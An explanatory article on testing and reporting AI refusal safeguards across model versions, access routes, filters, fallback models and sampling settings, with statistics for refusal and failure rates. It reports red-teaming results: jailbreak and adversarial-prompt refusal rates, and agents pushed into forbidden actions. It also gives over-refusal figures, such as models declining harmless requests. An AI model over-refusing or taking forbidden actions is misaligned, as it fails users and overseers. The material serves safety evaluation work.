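# Why an AI safeguard seen in one test cannot be assumed in another: testing and reporting across model versions, reasoning settings and contexts

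## What a safeguard test measures and why its result is limited to what was tested

An AI safeguard is anything that makes a deployed AI system less likely to help with harm. Most of these systems are chat models, which are large language models trained first to predict text and then to hold a conversation and follow instructions. To test a safeguard, testers send the system requests it should decline and count how often it declines them. Companies publish these counts in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

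The count describes one system on one set of requests. The same request may get a different answer if the model version, the amount of reasoning before the answer, or the text around the request changes. Some of the variation is chance. Anyone who runs a test or reads a published one therefore needs to know what the number measures and what would justify applying it to anything else.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

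A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness. In a long first stage, the model is trained on text from the internet and other sources. The resulting base model often continues a harmful question with a harmful answer. The model learns to refuse in later training, which uses examples of good responses and ratings of the model's own responses.

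In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured what this later training does. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and had GPT-4 label the answers. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the safety-trained chat version gave none. They also compared the two versions' next-token probabilities at each position and found most of the difference in the first few tokens of the answer. The training had made certain openings very probable after certain inputs, and 96.1% of the chat version's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The probability of a refusal depends on the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and on every word of the input, rather than on a rule that a program looks up before it answers, so it can change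 when either does.

Llama-2 is an old model, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training in these terms. It presents a method that spreads the effect of the training over a stretch of deliberation before the model commits to a response. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) is also based on the view that safety training works mainly through a small subset of tokens.

Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a refusal can form at more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five separate chains of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another more than answers that shared only the prompt. For some prompts, the outcome depended almost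 entirely on which chain the model produced.

### Three layers of safeguard

AI safeguards can have three layers: the model's own behaviour, filters on its inputs and outputs, and enforcement against accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all three for the company's current flagship. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs a fast classifier to find conversations that touch on biological or cyber risk, and passes these to a second model that can block a response. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds go to further review, and OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them.

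The layers overlap in practice. OpenAI switches the model to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it rates as higher risk, so two people can send the same words to the same model and get different answers. Coverage also depends on how users access the model, because one of the company's monitors, which checks for the model acting outside the user's instructions, does not run on one of its programming interfaces.

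A published refusal rate may cover one or more of these layers. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses on OpenAI's own set of severe biology prompts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, used its own prompts and scoring to test a configuration with safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal. Because the prompts and scoring differ as well as the layers, neither figure shows that the other is wrong, even though the result with safeguards on is lower.

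The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep bad actors away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The institute includes maintenance safeguards and recommends regular reassessment because a safeguard that was strong enough at launch can weaken as attackers find new methods, even if the provider changes nothing.

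### The terms of a test

The table defines the basic terms. Its examples all concern a pupil who asks a chat model to forge a sick note from a parent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A response that declines the request, wholly or in its harmful part | The model declines to forge the note and offers to help the pupil write to the teacher |
| Detection | The model or a filter recognises harmful intent or manipulated input, whether or not it then acts | The model remarks that the note would be a forgery, then writes it anyway |
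| Harmful compliance | A harmful answer to a harmful request | The model writes a convincing forged note |
| Over-refusal | Refusal of a harmless request | A parent asks for help with a genuine sick note and the model declines |
| Configuration | Everything that fixes the tested system: model version, access route, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, reasoning setting, sampling settings and active filters | The March version, through the programming interface, with the instruction "You are a homework helper", no tools, reasoning off, default randomness and the provider's filter on |
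| Run | One response to one prompt in one configuration | The pupil's request, sent once; sending it again makes a second run |
| Judge | The person or model that labels each response as refusal, partial help or compliance | A teacher reads the reply and marks it "refusal" |

A configuration describes more than a model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network with its weights, from a system that incorporates it. Users interact with the system.

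The harmful-compliance rate need not equal one minus the refusal rate, since a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing and without giving anything harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found this with requests for hate speech: some answers that fulfilled the request contained nothing toxic. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore define two separate quantities:

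over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful-compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

Across 21 open models, how often a model refused harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (a coefficient of −0.032). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused a harmless request for help with a website for debate and free speech. A model that refuses often may simply be reacting to alarming words.

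All of these rates depend on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the same judge model and varied only its instructions. Across twelve versions of the instructions, the measured harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A comparison of two systems is therefore unreliable unless the same judge, with the same instructions, labelled both systems' responses.

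### The formula and the missing premise

Let *c* be a configuration and *D* a set of prompts. For each prompt *x* in *D*, let *p*(*c*, *x*) be the probability that a single run ends in a refusal, according to a fixed judge. The refusal rate is the average of these probabilities:

*r*(*c*, *D*) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*c*, *x*), summed over the *N* prompts *x* in *D*

A tester never observes *r*(*c*, *D*) directly, but can estimate it by running every prompt the same number of times. If *k* of the *n* total runs end in refusal, the estimate is *k*/*n*.

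Suppose the estimate is 98%, and someone wants to say that another configuration, *c*′, also refuses about 98% of the time. The argument needs a further premise:

|*r*(*c*′, *D*) − *r*(*c*, *D*)| ≤ *ε*, for some small *ε*

If a tester can defend *ε* = 0.03, then a true refusal rate of 98% in *c* implies a rate of at least 95% in *c*′. Without such a bound, the rate in *c*′ could be anything from zero to one, whatever the result in *c*. More runs in *c* make the estimate of *r*(*c*, *D*) more precise but do not measure how much the rate differs in *c*′. The bound needs separate evidence, most directly from running the same prompts in *c*′.

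A safeguard's test result may also fail to hold when the prompts change. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no upper limit on harm under another, unless some assumption links the two. The proof constructs a case in which all the harm comes from prompts that the test almost never samples and real users almost always send. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, also compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. ExecutiveGov, reporting on a 2026 publication by the US standards agency NIST, gives the statistical terms for this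 distinction, with *benchmark accuracy* meaning performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* meaning performance across the broader population of similar questions.

Even a well-supported premise is limited because *r* is an average. Two configurations may each refuse 95 out of 100 prompts but fail on a different five. Equal rates do not show that both configurations will treat any particular prompt the same way.

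The rate can change for several reasons. Retraining alters the model's weights. On one fixed set of adversarial biology prompts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 5.8% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 97.3%. The gap is so wide partly because the attackers that wrote the prompts had aimed them at earlier models. A different reasoning setting changes how the model reaches its answer, and a different system prompt or earlier conversation changes the text it conditions on. Filters may also differ between access routes. In one case, a model refused on the website but not through the API, the provider's programming interface.

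The setting that controls how randomly the software samples can change *p*(*c*, *x*), so it is part of the configuration. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* recommends testing at every such setting available to the user. When the setting is fixed, random sampling affects only the estimate of *r*, not *r* itself.

A safety result sometimes holds well enough when the setup changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six frontier models in four configurations, once with direct access and three times through different kinds of scaffold, which is software that wraps the model and organises its work. Two of the scaffolds had limited effects on the pooled safety scores. The third, which splits a task among several calls to the model, lowered them by 7.3 percentage points. Switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form moved the scores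 by about 5 to 20 points, and many testers would not think to report that change. These tests covered bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the effects may differ in size for dangerous requests. The results still suggest that intuition is a poor guide to which changes matter.

### Existence finding, rate and guarantee

A claim about a safeguard can be an existence finding ("it failed at least once"), a rate ("it fails in about 2% of runs") or a guarantee ("it does not fail"). Readers easily mistake one for another, but a single observation is very different evidence for each. The table applies only if the judge labelled the response correctly.

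| Claim about configuration *c* | After one failure | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Existence finding: it failed at least once | Proven | Still open |
| Rate: it fails in a share *q* of runs | Rules out only *q* = 0 | Rules out only *q* = 1 |
| Guarantee: it never fails | Refuted | Still open |

A model whose safeguard fails on a prompt 95% of the time will still refuse that prompt in about one run out of 20, so a single refusal is very weak evidence that the system is safe. A single failure is equally weak evidence of how often the safeguard fails, especially when the tester does not report how many attempts came before it.

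To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs the number of runs as well as the number of failures. For 520 prompts with no harmful output, Kaur gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or roughly one in 174, provided that the prompts are close to independent. Even one failure among the 520 can be reassuring. A tester comparing two possible true rates should expect about five failures if the rate is 1% and between two and three if it is 0.5%. Seeing only one favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, according to Kaur's figures, though it also refutes any claim that the system never fails.

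No number of refusals can guarantee that a model will refuse again, because the next prompt or run may differ. In a test with planted targets that GPT-6 Astra was not supposed to attack, the model attacked none, but OpenAI cautions in the system card that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

A failure, like a refusal, proves something only about the setup tested. If the March version gives a harmful answer through the programming interface, that proves the March version could produce one by that route. Saying that the June version does so too is a claim about *c*′, and the provider may have retrained the model specifically to remove the fault. OpenAI retested previously known jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) on GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards, and reported no material regressions on those it tested.

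## Recording exactly which system was tested

A refusal rate is of little use if nobody can tell which configuration produced it. Providers reassign existing model names to new versions, change filters without changing the model name, and sometimes pass a request to a different model. Much of this is hard to reconstruct afterwards, so before sending the first prompt, the tester should record the model name, date, access route, host, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting, temperature, active filters, account type and any automatic switch to another model.

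### Model name and date

A snapshot is a model version that the provider says it will not change. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a different version at any time. A tester who uses an alias without noting it may pool results from two models and report them as results from one.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to put a date in its snapshot names, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias. In October 2025, it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards have no date but still refer to snapshots.

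OpenAI offers an alias called chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the alias's release to 5 May 2026 and lists five updates by 24 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one name under snapshots and aliases, gpt-6-astra, so a tester can't tell from the name whether OpenAI will keep the model fixed. The safest practice is to record the exact name sent and the name returned with each response.

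Even a snapshot keeps only part of the system constant. Anthropic keeps the weights the same for each name but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It describes the resulting differences as minor, but safety classifiers are themselves safeguards, so such changes are more likely to affect a safeguard test than most other tests. OpenAI made a change of this kind on 25 September 2026, when it repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. It kept the same names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

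If a report gives the date of a test, readers can compare it with the provider's list of changes. Without the date, they may attribute the effects of a provider's change to chance or the prompt.

Recording the exact version also matters because providers retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gave notice for Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, 60 days before its retirement. Requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. Testers should therefore save every response in full,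 so that others can label the responses again even years after the model is retired.

### Access route, host and account

The access route is how the tester reached the model, such as through the API or the website. A website adds its own system prompt, tools and settings, so recording the route helps readers avoid assuming that an API result also holds on the website.

The host is the company whose computers run the model, which may not be the developer. Amazon, for example, offers GPT-6 Astra under a different name and through its own endpoints. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one endpoint that exists only in Oregon and another that can send requests across regions. Results can also differ between hosts. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate scientific claims from 0 to 100. They first tried OpenRouter, a service that passes requests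 to many providers, but abandoned it after finding differences of up to 10 points from the developers' own APIs.

With open models, the host also chooses the numerical precision, meaning how many bits it uses to store each weight. Lower precision saves memory but slightly changes the model's probabilities, which may be enough to change the answer to a borderline prompt. A tester who doesn't record the host and precision may attribute a difference to the model when the host introduced it.

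The type of account can determine which model answers. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, free and logged-out users did not get it, and access in managed workspaces could depend on the administrator's settings. Safeguards can also differ between accounts. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions account trust signals as a factor in the company's filters and describes programmes that give verified organisations access with fewer restrictions. The record should state the plan and any special approval, so that readers don't mistake a trusted tester's result for an ordinary user's.

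Testing can change how the provider treats an account. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to higher-risk accounts, and an account that sends hundreds of harmful prompts may start to look like one. It therefore helps to record what the account did before the test. If one account is used to test several configurations, mixing their runs in random order keeps any change in treatment from affecting only the last configuration.

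### System prompt, tools and settings

The record should include the full system prompt, or "none" if the tester sent none. Otherwise a reader may mistake the effect of an operator's instruction for the model's trained behaviour. On a website, the provider usually adds a prompt that the tester cannot see, so the entry should be "unknown".

Tools bring in text that the tester didn't write. On Claude's website, the safety checks scan memory, files and web search results as well as the user's message, so a file can trigger a filter on a harmless request. Recording which tools were active keeps the tester from blaming the prompt when this happens.

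Recording the reasoning setting as "default" is not enough, because the default can change between models. OpenAI's default was medium reasoning for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1 and medium again for GPT-5.5. If two testers both used the default, one may have tested a model that reasoned and the other a model that did not.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 the software should always choose the most probable one. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, accept no custom temperature. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for such settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an API error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1. The record should give the temperature that the API accepted, because readers will otherwise misjudge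 how much of the variation between runs came from random sampling.

Published studies often give some of these items and leave out others. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. Its description of the set-up gives the temperature (0.5) and how the researchers accessed each model: OpenAI's API for OpenAI's models, Google's Vertex AI for Google's and Anthropic's, and their own machines for open models. But it names one model only as GPT-4o, and OpenAI has published more than one dated snapshot under that name.

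### Filters and automatic switching

A tester should record which filters were active and save any information the response gives about them, to avoid attributing a filter's refusal to the model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier declines a request, the company's API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, and the category identifies the classifier that acted. Some refusals fit no named category and leave the field empty, so an empty field is only weak evidence that the model itself refused.

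A classifier can also stop a response partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, but a tester should keep it for the judge because it may already contain something harmful.

Some systems send a blocked request to another model, called a fallback. Claude's website does this by default with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A cybersecurity request that the filters flag may go to the less capable Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology request to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 5. The website shows a notice, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. In the API, fallback is off until the customer configures it.

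If the tester doesn't record a switch to a fallback model, that model's answers may be counted as the original model's. Repeated runs make this easier to miss. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered. The API identifies a conversation by its opening content, so it may treat repeated runs of one prompt as the same conversation. If a tester sends a prompt 20 times to Claude Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and the filter blocks the first run, Opus 4.8 may answer all 20 and Fable 5 may receive the prompt only once.

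The simplest protection is to leave fallback off. If the test has to include it, the tester should save the name of the model that answered with every response. Keeping the provider's raw output also helps, because testing software may rename the fields. For example, Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a final refusal by Anthropic's filters as "content_filter".

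### A study across four dates and two access routes

The study by Scarso and colleagues is unusual because they repeatedly tested both the API and the website. They tested Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in four rounds: two in late October and early November 2025, one in late November and one in February 2026. The first two rounds covered one model from each family, and the last covered 24 versions through the API and nine through the website.

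Each model rated three statements for scientific reliability. One was basic evolutionary biology, one was a discredited theory of inheritance, and the target statement was a pseudo-scientific argument for preserving the genetic integrity of ethnic groups. The researchers asked for a single whole number and no explanation. API tests used a temperature of 0, with 20 to 30 runs in random order. For the website, they typed each prompt by hand into a new chat, using two accounts per model and clearing the browser's cache between sessions.

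All the models rated the two control statements about as expected, with means of 95 to 100 for the first and 0 to 5 for the second. Two models sometimes refused to rate the target. The table shows the results for these two models and their successors.

| Model | Access route | Date | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Website | November 2025 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | November 2025 | 0 of 20 |
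| Claude Opus 4.5 | API | February 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Website | February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | API | November 2025 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | API | February 2026 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | API | February 2026 | 0 of 20 |

The clearest result is the difference between Claude Opus 4.1's responses on the website and through the API. On the website, the model declined to give a score every time, saying that one would lend scientific credibility to the claim, while through the API it returned 25 every time. A tester with access to only one of these would have reported a refusal rate of either 100% or zero. The study cannot show what caused the difference, because the website and the API may differ in system prompt, temperature, tools and filters all at once.

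Scarso and colleagues also conclude that Claude's refusal disappeared in the next release. The evidence for this is weak. They tested that release, Opus 4.5, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. On the website, refusals fell from 15 of 15 with Opus 4.1 to none with Opus 4.6. But those tests were almost three months apart and did not include Opus 4.5, and the researchers did not retest Opus 4.1 on the website in February. The change could have come with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or an update to the website.

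The researchers describe GPT-5.1 Chat as refusing inconsistently within a single version, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat* shows that the name is an alias for whichever GPT-5.1 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. No dated snapshot exists. Each round of tests lasted only two days, so the mixture of refusals and ratings within a round probably reflects one version. The 6 refusals in November and 3 in February may come from different versions, although OpenAI's changelog records no change to the alias between those dates. OpenAI did update the alias for GPT-5.2 Chat on 10 February, four days before the last tests began. With 20 runs each, the drop from 3 refusals to none could also be chance.

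Nobody outside OpenAI can easily settle the matter now, because OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.1 Chat on 23 July 2026 and GPT-5.2 Chat on 10 August.

Grok 4 changed the most over time. In the first round, its ratings of the target on the website ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. In the second, about two weeks later, they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0. The API mean was 24.8 in both rounds. Scarso and colleagues attribute the change to a silent update of the website, and point out that Musk reposted a message about changes to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, between the two rounds.

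Something on the website almost certainly changed, but it may have been the system prompt or the model. Later that month, a different model, Grok 4 Fast, gave the target exactly 70 in all 20 API runs, so the website may have begun sending requests to that model or a similar one. A website test records the model name shown on the screen. If the response doesn't also include a model name, it is hard to tell whether the prompt or the model changed.

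In February, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the website, where 13 of 15 answers were 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement, partly because they came without reasoning. However, the prompt specified a number and no explanation, so the missing reasoning is poor evidence of a breakdown. One response gave 40 and then added a 0, which is a stronger sign of instability.

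The results from Scarso and colleagues suggest that deployment can greatly affect a model's stance on such claims, and that the effect is hard to predict. Their own conclusion is broader: that the stance depends on how the provider deploys the model and is not a stable property of the model. In February, they tested eight models through both the API and the website. The two scores differed by more than 20 points for three models and by less than 10 for the other five. GPT-5.2 scored 20.0 through the API and 20.6 on the website.

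The study also does not measure protection against dangerous requests. It asked for a rating of one target claim. A model that rates the claim at 15 out of 100 has largely rejected it, so losing a refusal here matters much less than it would if the user had asked for help with a weapon.

### What tests with filters on and off can show

A test with filters off measures the model's own behaviour. A harmful answer then shows that the model can produce one, but not that an ordinary user could obtain it, since a filter might have blocked it. With filters on, a harmful answer shows that it got past every active safeguard. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a filter may have blocked a request that the model would have answered.

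A filter-off result can still set a limit on the filtered system. Let *h*(off) be the harmful-compliance rate without filters, and *b* the share of the model's harmful answers that the filters block. If the filters only block, and everything else stays the same, then:

*h*(on) = *h*(off) × (1 − *b*)

The rate of harmful answers cannot be higher with filters on than with them off. If the model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and the filters block 90% of those answers, the rate falls to 1%.

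Automatic switching removes this guarantee. Let *f* be the share of harmful requests that go to a fallback model, and *q* the share of those to which the fallback gives a harmful answer. The formula becomes:

*h*(on) = *h*(off) × (1 − *b*) + *f* × *q*

Suppose the filters in the same example send 30% of requests to a fallback, and the fallback gives harmful answers to 40% of them. That adds 12 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers, bringing it to 13%, which is higher than the original model's rate without filters. These figures are invented, and a less capable model's answers may do less harm. But a tester who wants to know what users can obtain has to test the system with switching turned on.

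A low rate with filters on is weak evidence of a low rate in the underlying model, or through any access route with weaker filters. The result may also go out of date sooner than one measured without filters, since the provider can change a filter without renaming the model.

To find out how much the filters contribute, the tester needs to run the same prompts on the same model with and without them. Outsiders often can't do this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists safety classifiers for Fable 5 and none for Mythos 5, but any difference in results between the two could also come from the models themselves, unless the provider confirms that everything else is the same.

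### A completed record

This sample record is for an invented test of whether a homework helper will forge a parent's sick note. The tester would fill it in before sending the first prompt, noting anything that is unknown.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | claude-opus-5-5; a snapshot under Anthropic's naming rules |
| Date | Testing begins 25 November 2026, 09:10 UTC |
| Access route | API |
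| Host and numerical precision | Anthropic's own service; precision unknown |
| System prompt | "You are a homework helper." (full text) |
| Tools | None; no files, memory or web search |
| Reasoning setting | Adaptive thinking, set in every request |
| Temperature | Not set; provider's default |
| Active filters | Anthropic's standard safety classifiers on; no exemption |
| Account type | New organisation account; no verification programme; no earlier tests with harmful prompts |
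| Automatic switch to another model | Off; fallback not configured |
| To save with every response | Full text, including partial answers; name of the answering model; stop reason; refusal category; time |

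## Repeating each prompt and stating the uncertainty

The same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, even if the recorded test conditions stay the same. A tester has to decide how many prompts to use and how many times to run each one, then report a margin of error that fits those choices.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

The main cause is sampling, the random choice of each token. If the model gives token *i* a score of *z*ᵢ, the probability of that token at temperature *T* is:

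*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), summed over all tokens *j*

Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer, and at temperature 1 it refuses in 90% of runs and answers harmfully in 10%. Halving the temperature squares the odds of refusal, from 9:1 to 81:1, so harmful answers fall to about 1.2% of runs. At temperature 0 the model always refuses, because it always picks the more probable opening.

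A tester who chose temperature 0 to get cleaner data would therefore report no failures on this prompt, while users at temperature 1 would get a harmful answer one time in ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and can shift the average score in either direction.

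Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. For example, in standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same prompt producing different text when run alone and when run in a batch.

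In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab calls varying server load the main reason that almost all such services give inconsistent output. Many large models also send each token through only some of their parts, and this routing can amplify small numerical differences, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). Customers of a commercial API can't control the server load or the routing.

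People who run an open model themselves can remove the variation, but this slows the model down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical output in 1,000 runs of one small model, but lost about 61.5% of its throughput. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version was about 34% slower on average. That version also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that answers at higher temperatures repeat exactly. This helps others reproduce a particular failure, but estimating how often it happens still takes many runs with different seeds.

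### How often the decision changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

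Those figures overstate how unstable any single configuration is, because the 20 runs cover four temperatures. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed within the five runs at one temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
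| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

A change from refusal to partial help counts here too, so some of these flips involve no full compliance.

For Llama, Larsen also calculated how often a single run matched the majority label for its prompt. The match rate was 92.5% when the majority came from all 20 runs, 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three runs raised the rate to only about 95% at the higher temperatures. With all temperatures pooled, it took ten runs to pass 97%.

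Larsen calls the majority label "ground truth", but it comes from the same runs it is compared with, which makes a single run look more reliable than it is. Larsen had only five runs at each temperature. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply, at least three of five runs will always agree, and a run picked from the five will match the majority about 69% of the time on average, although a new run has only a 50% chance of matching it.

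The choice of prompts also affects how much instability a test finds. In the Llama results, Larsen's keyword search found 112 copyright-related requests, and 89.3% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. A test set with few copyright requests would probably show fewer flips.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found far more stability at temperature 0. They mainly studied changes to prompt wording, but they also sent 370 unchanged prompts five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's wording differed in 98% of repeats, but neither model went from a safe answer to an unsafe one on any prompt (95% interval: 0 to 1.0% of prompts).

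The two studies used different methods, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues used a yes-or-no label for unsafe compliance, which might not change when a model moves from refusal to partial help. Their prompts covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence, but not the copyright requests that were so unstable in Larsen's data. Their judge ran at temperature 0 and Larsen's at 1. The studies also tested different models, so a tester shouldn't assume that either result holds for another system.

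### What a small number of failures can show

If every run fails with probability *q*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* that makes this chance 5%:

*q*(upper) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With no failures in 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. A system that fails in 1% of runs would still pass such a test about one time in 20. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 runs without a failure. Kaur's bound of 0.57% for 520 prompts comes from the same calculation.

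If the 300 runs are 300 different prompts run once each, and the tester drew them at random, the result puts a bound on the average failure rate for prompts of that kind. Running one prompt 300 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only.

If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A failure rate that looks negligible in a test may therefore matter a great deal if users can retry freely.

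However, this formula uses the failure rate for a particular prompt, and a test usually reports an average across prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has an average rate of 1%. So does a model that always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. With 100 attempts per prompt, the first model would fail at least once on about 63% of prompts and the second on 1%.

Recent models appear to fall between these extremes. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, against a simulated user who pushed them towards forbidden actions. They ran each scenario up to ten times and counted the scenarios with at least one unsafe outcome.

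| Model | At least one failure in 1 run | In 10 runs | Expected in 10 if all scenarios were equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 51% | 93% |

The last column applies the formula to the single-run figures. The actual results are much lower, which suggests that a minority of scenarios account for most of the failures. Still, a single run would have missed most of the scenarios in which GPT-5.6 Sol can fail. Because the simulated user adapts to the agent's replies, these figures reflect variation in both the agent and the user, so they can't be compared directly with Larsen's.

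Even a large test uses far fewer queries than a deployed system receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts to a larger number of queries, for example from 1,000 to 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts, so they are better for planning than for ruling out a failure.

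Small counts are also weak evidence of change. In the study by Scarso and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 3 of 20 runs and GPT-5.2 Chat in none of 20. If both models had the same true refusal rate, all three refusals would come from the same model by chance about 23% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided *p* ≈ 0.23), so the data don't show a change.

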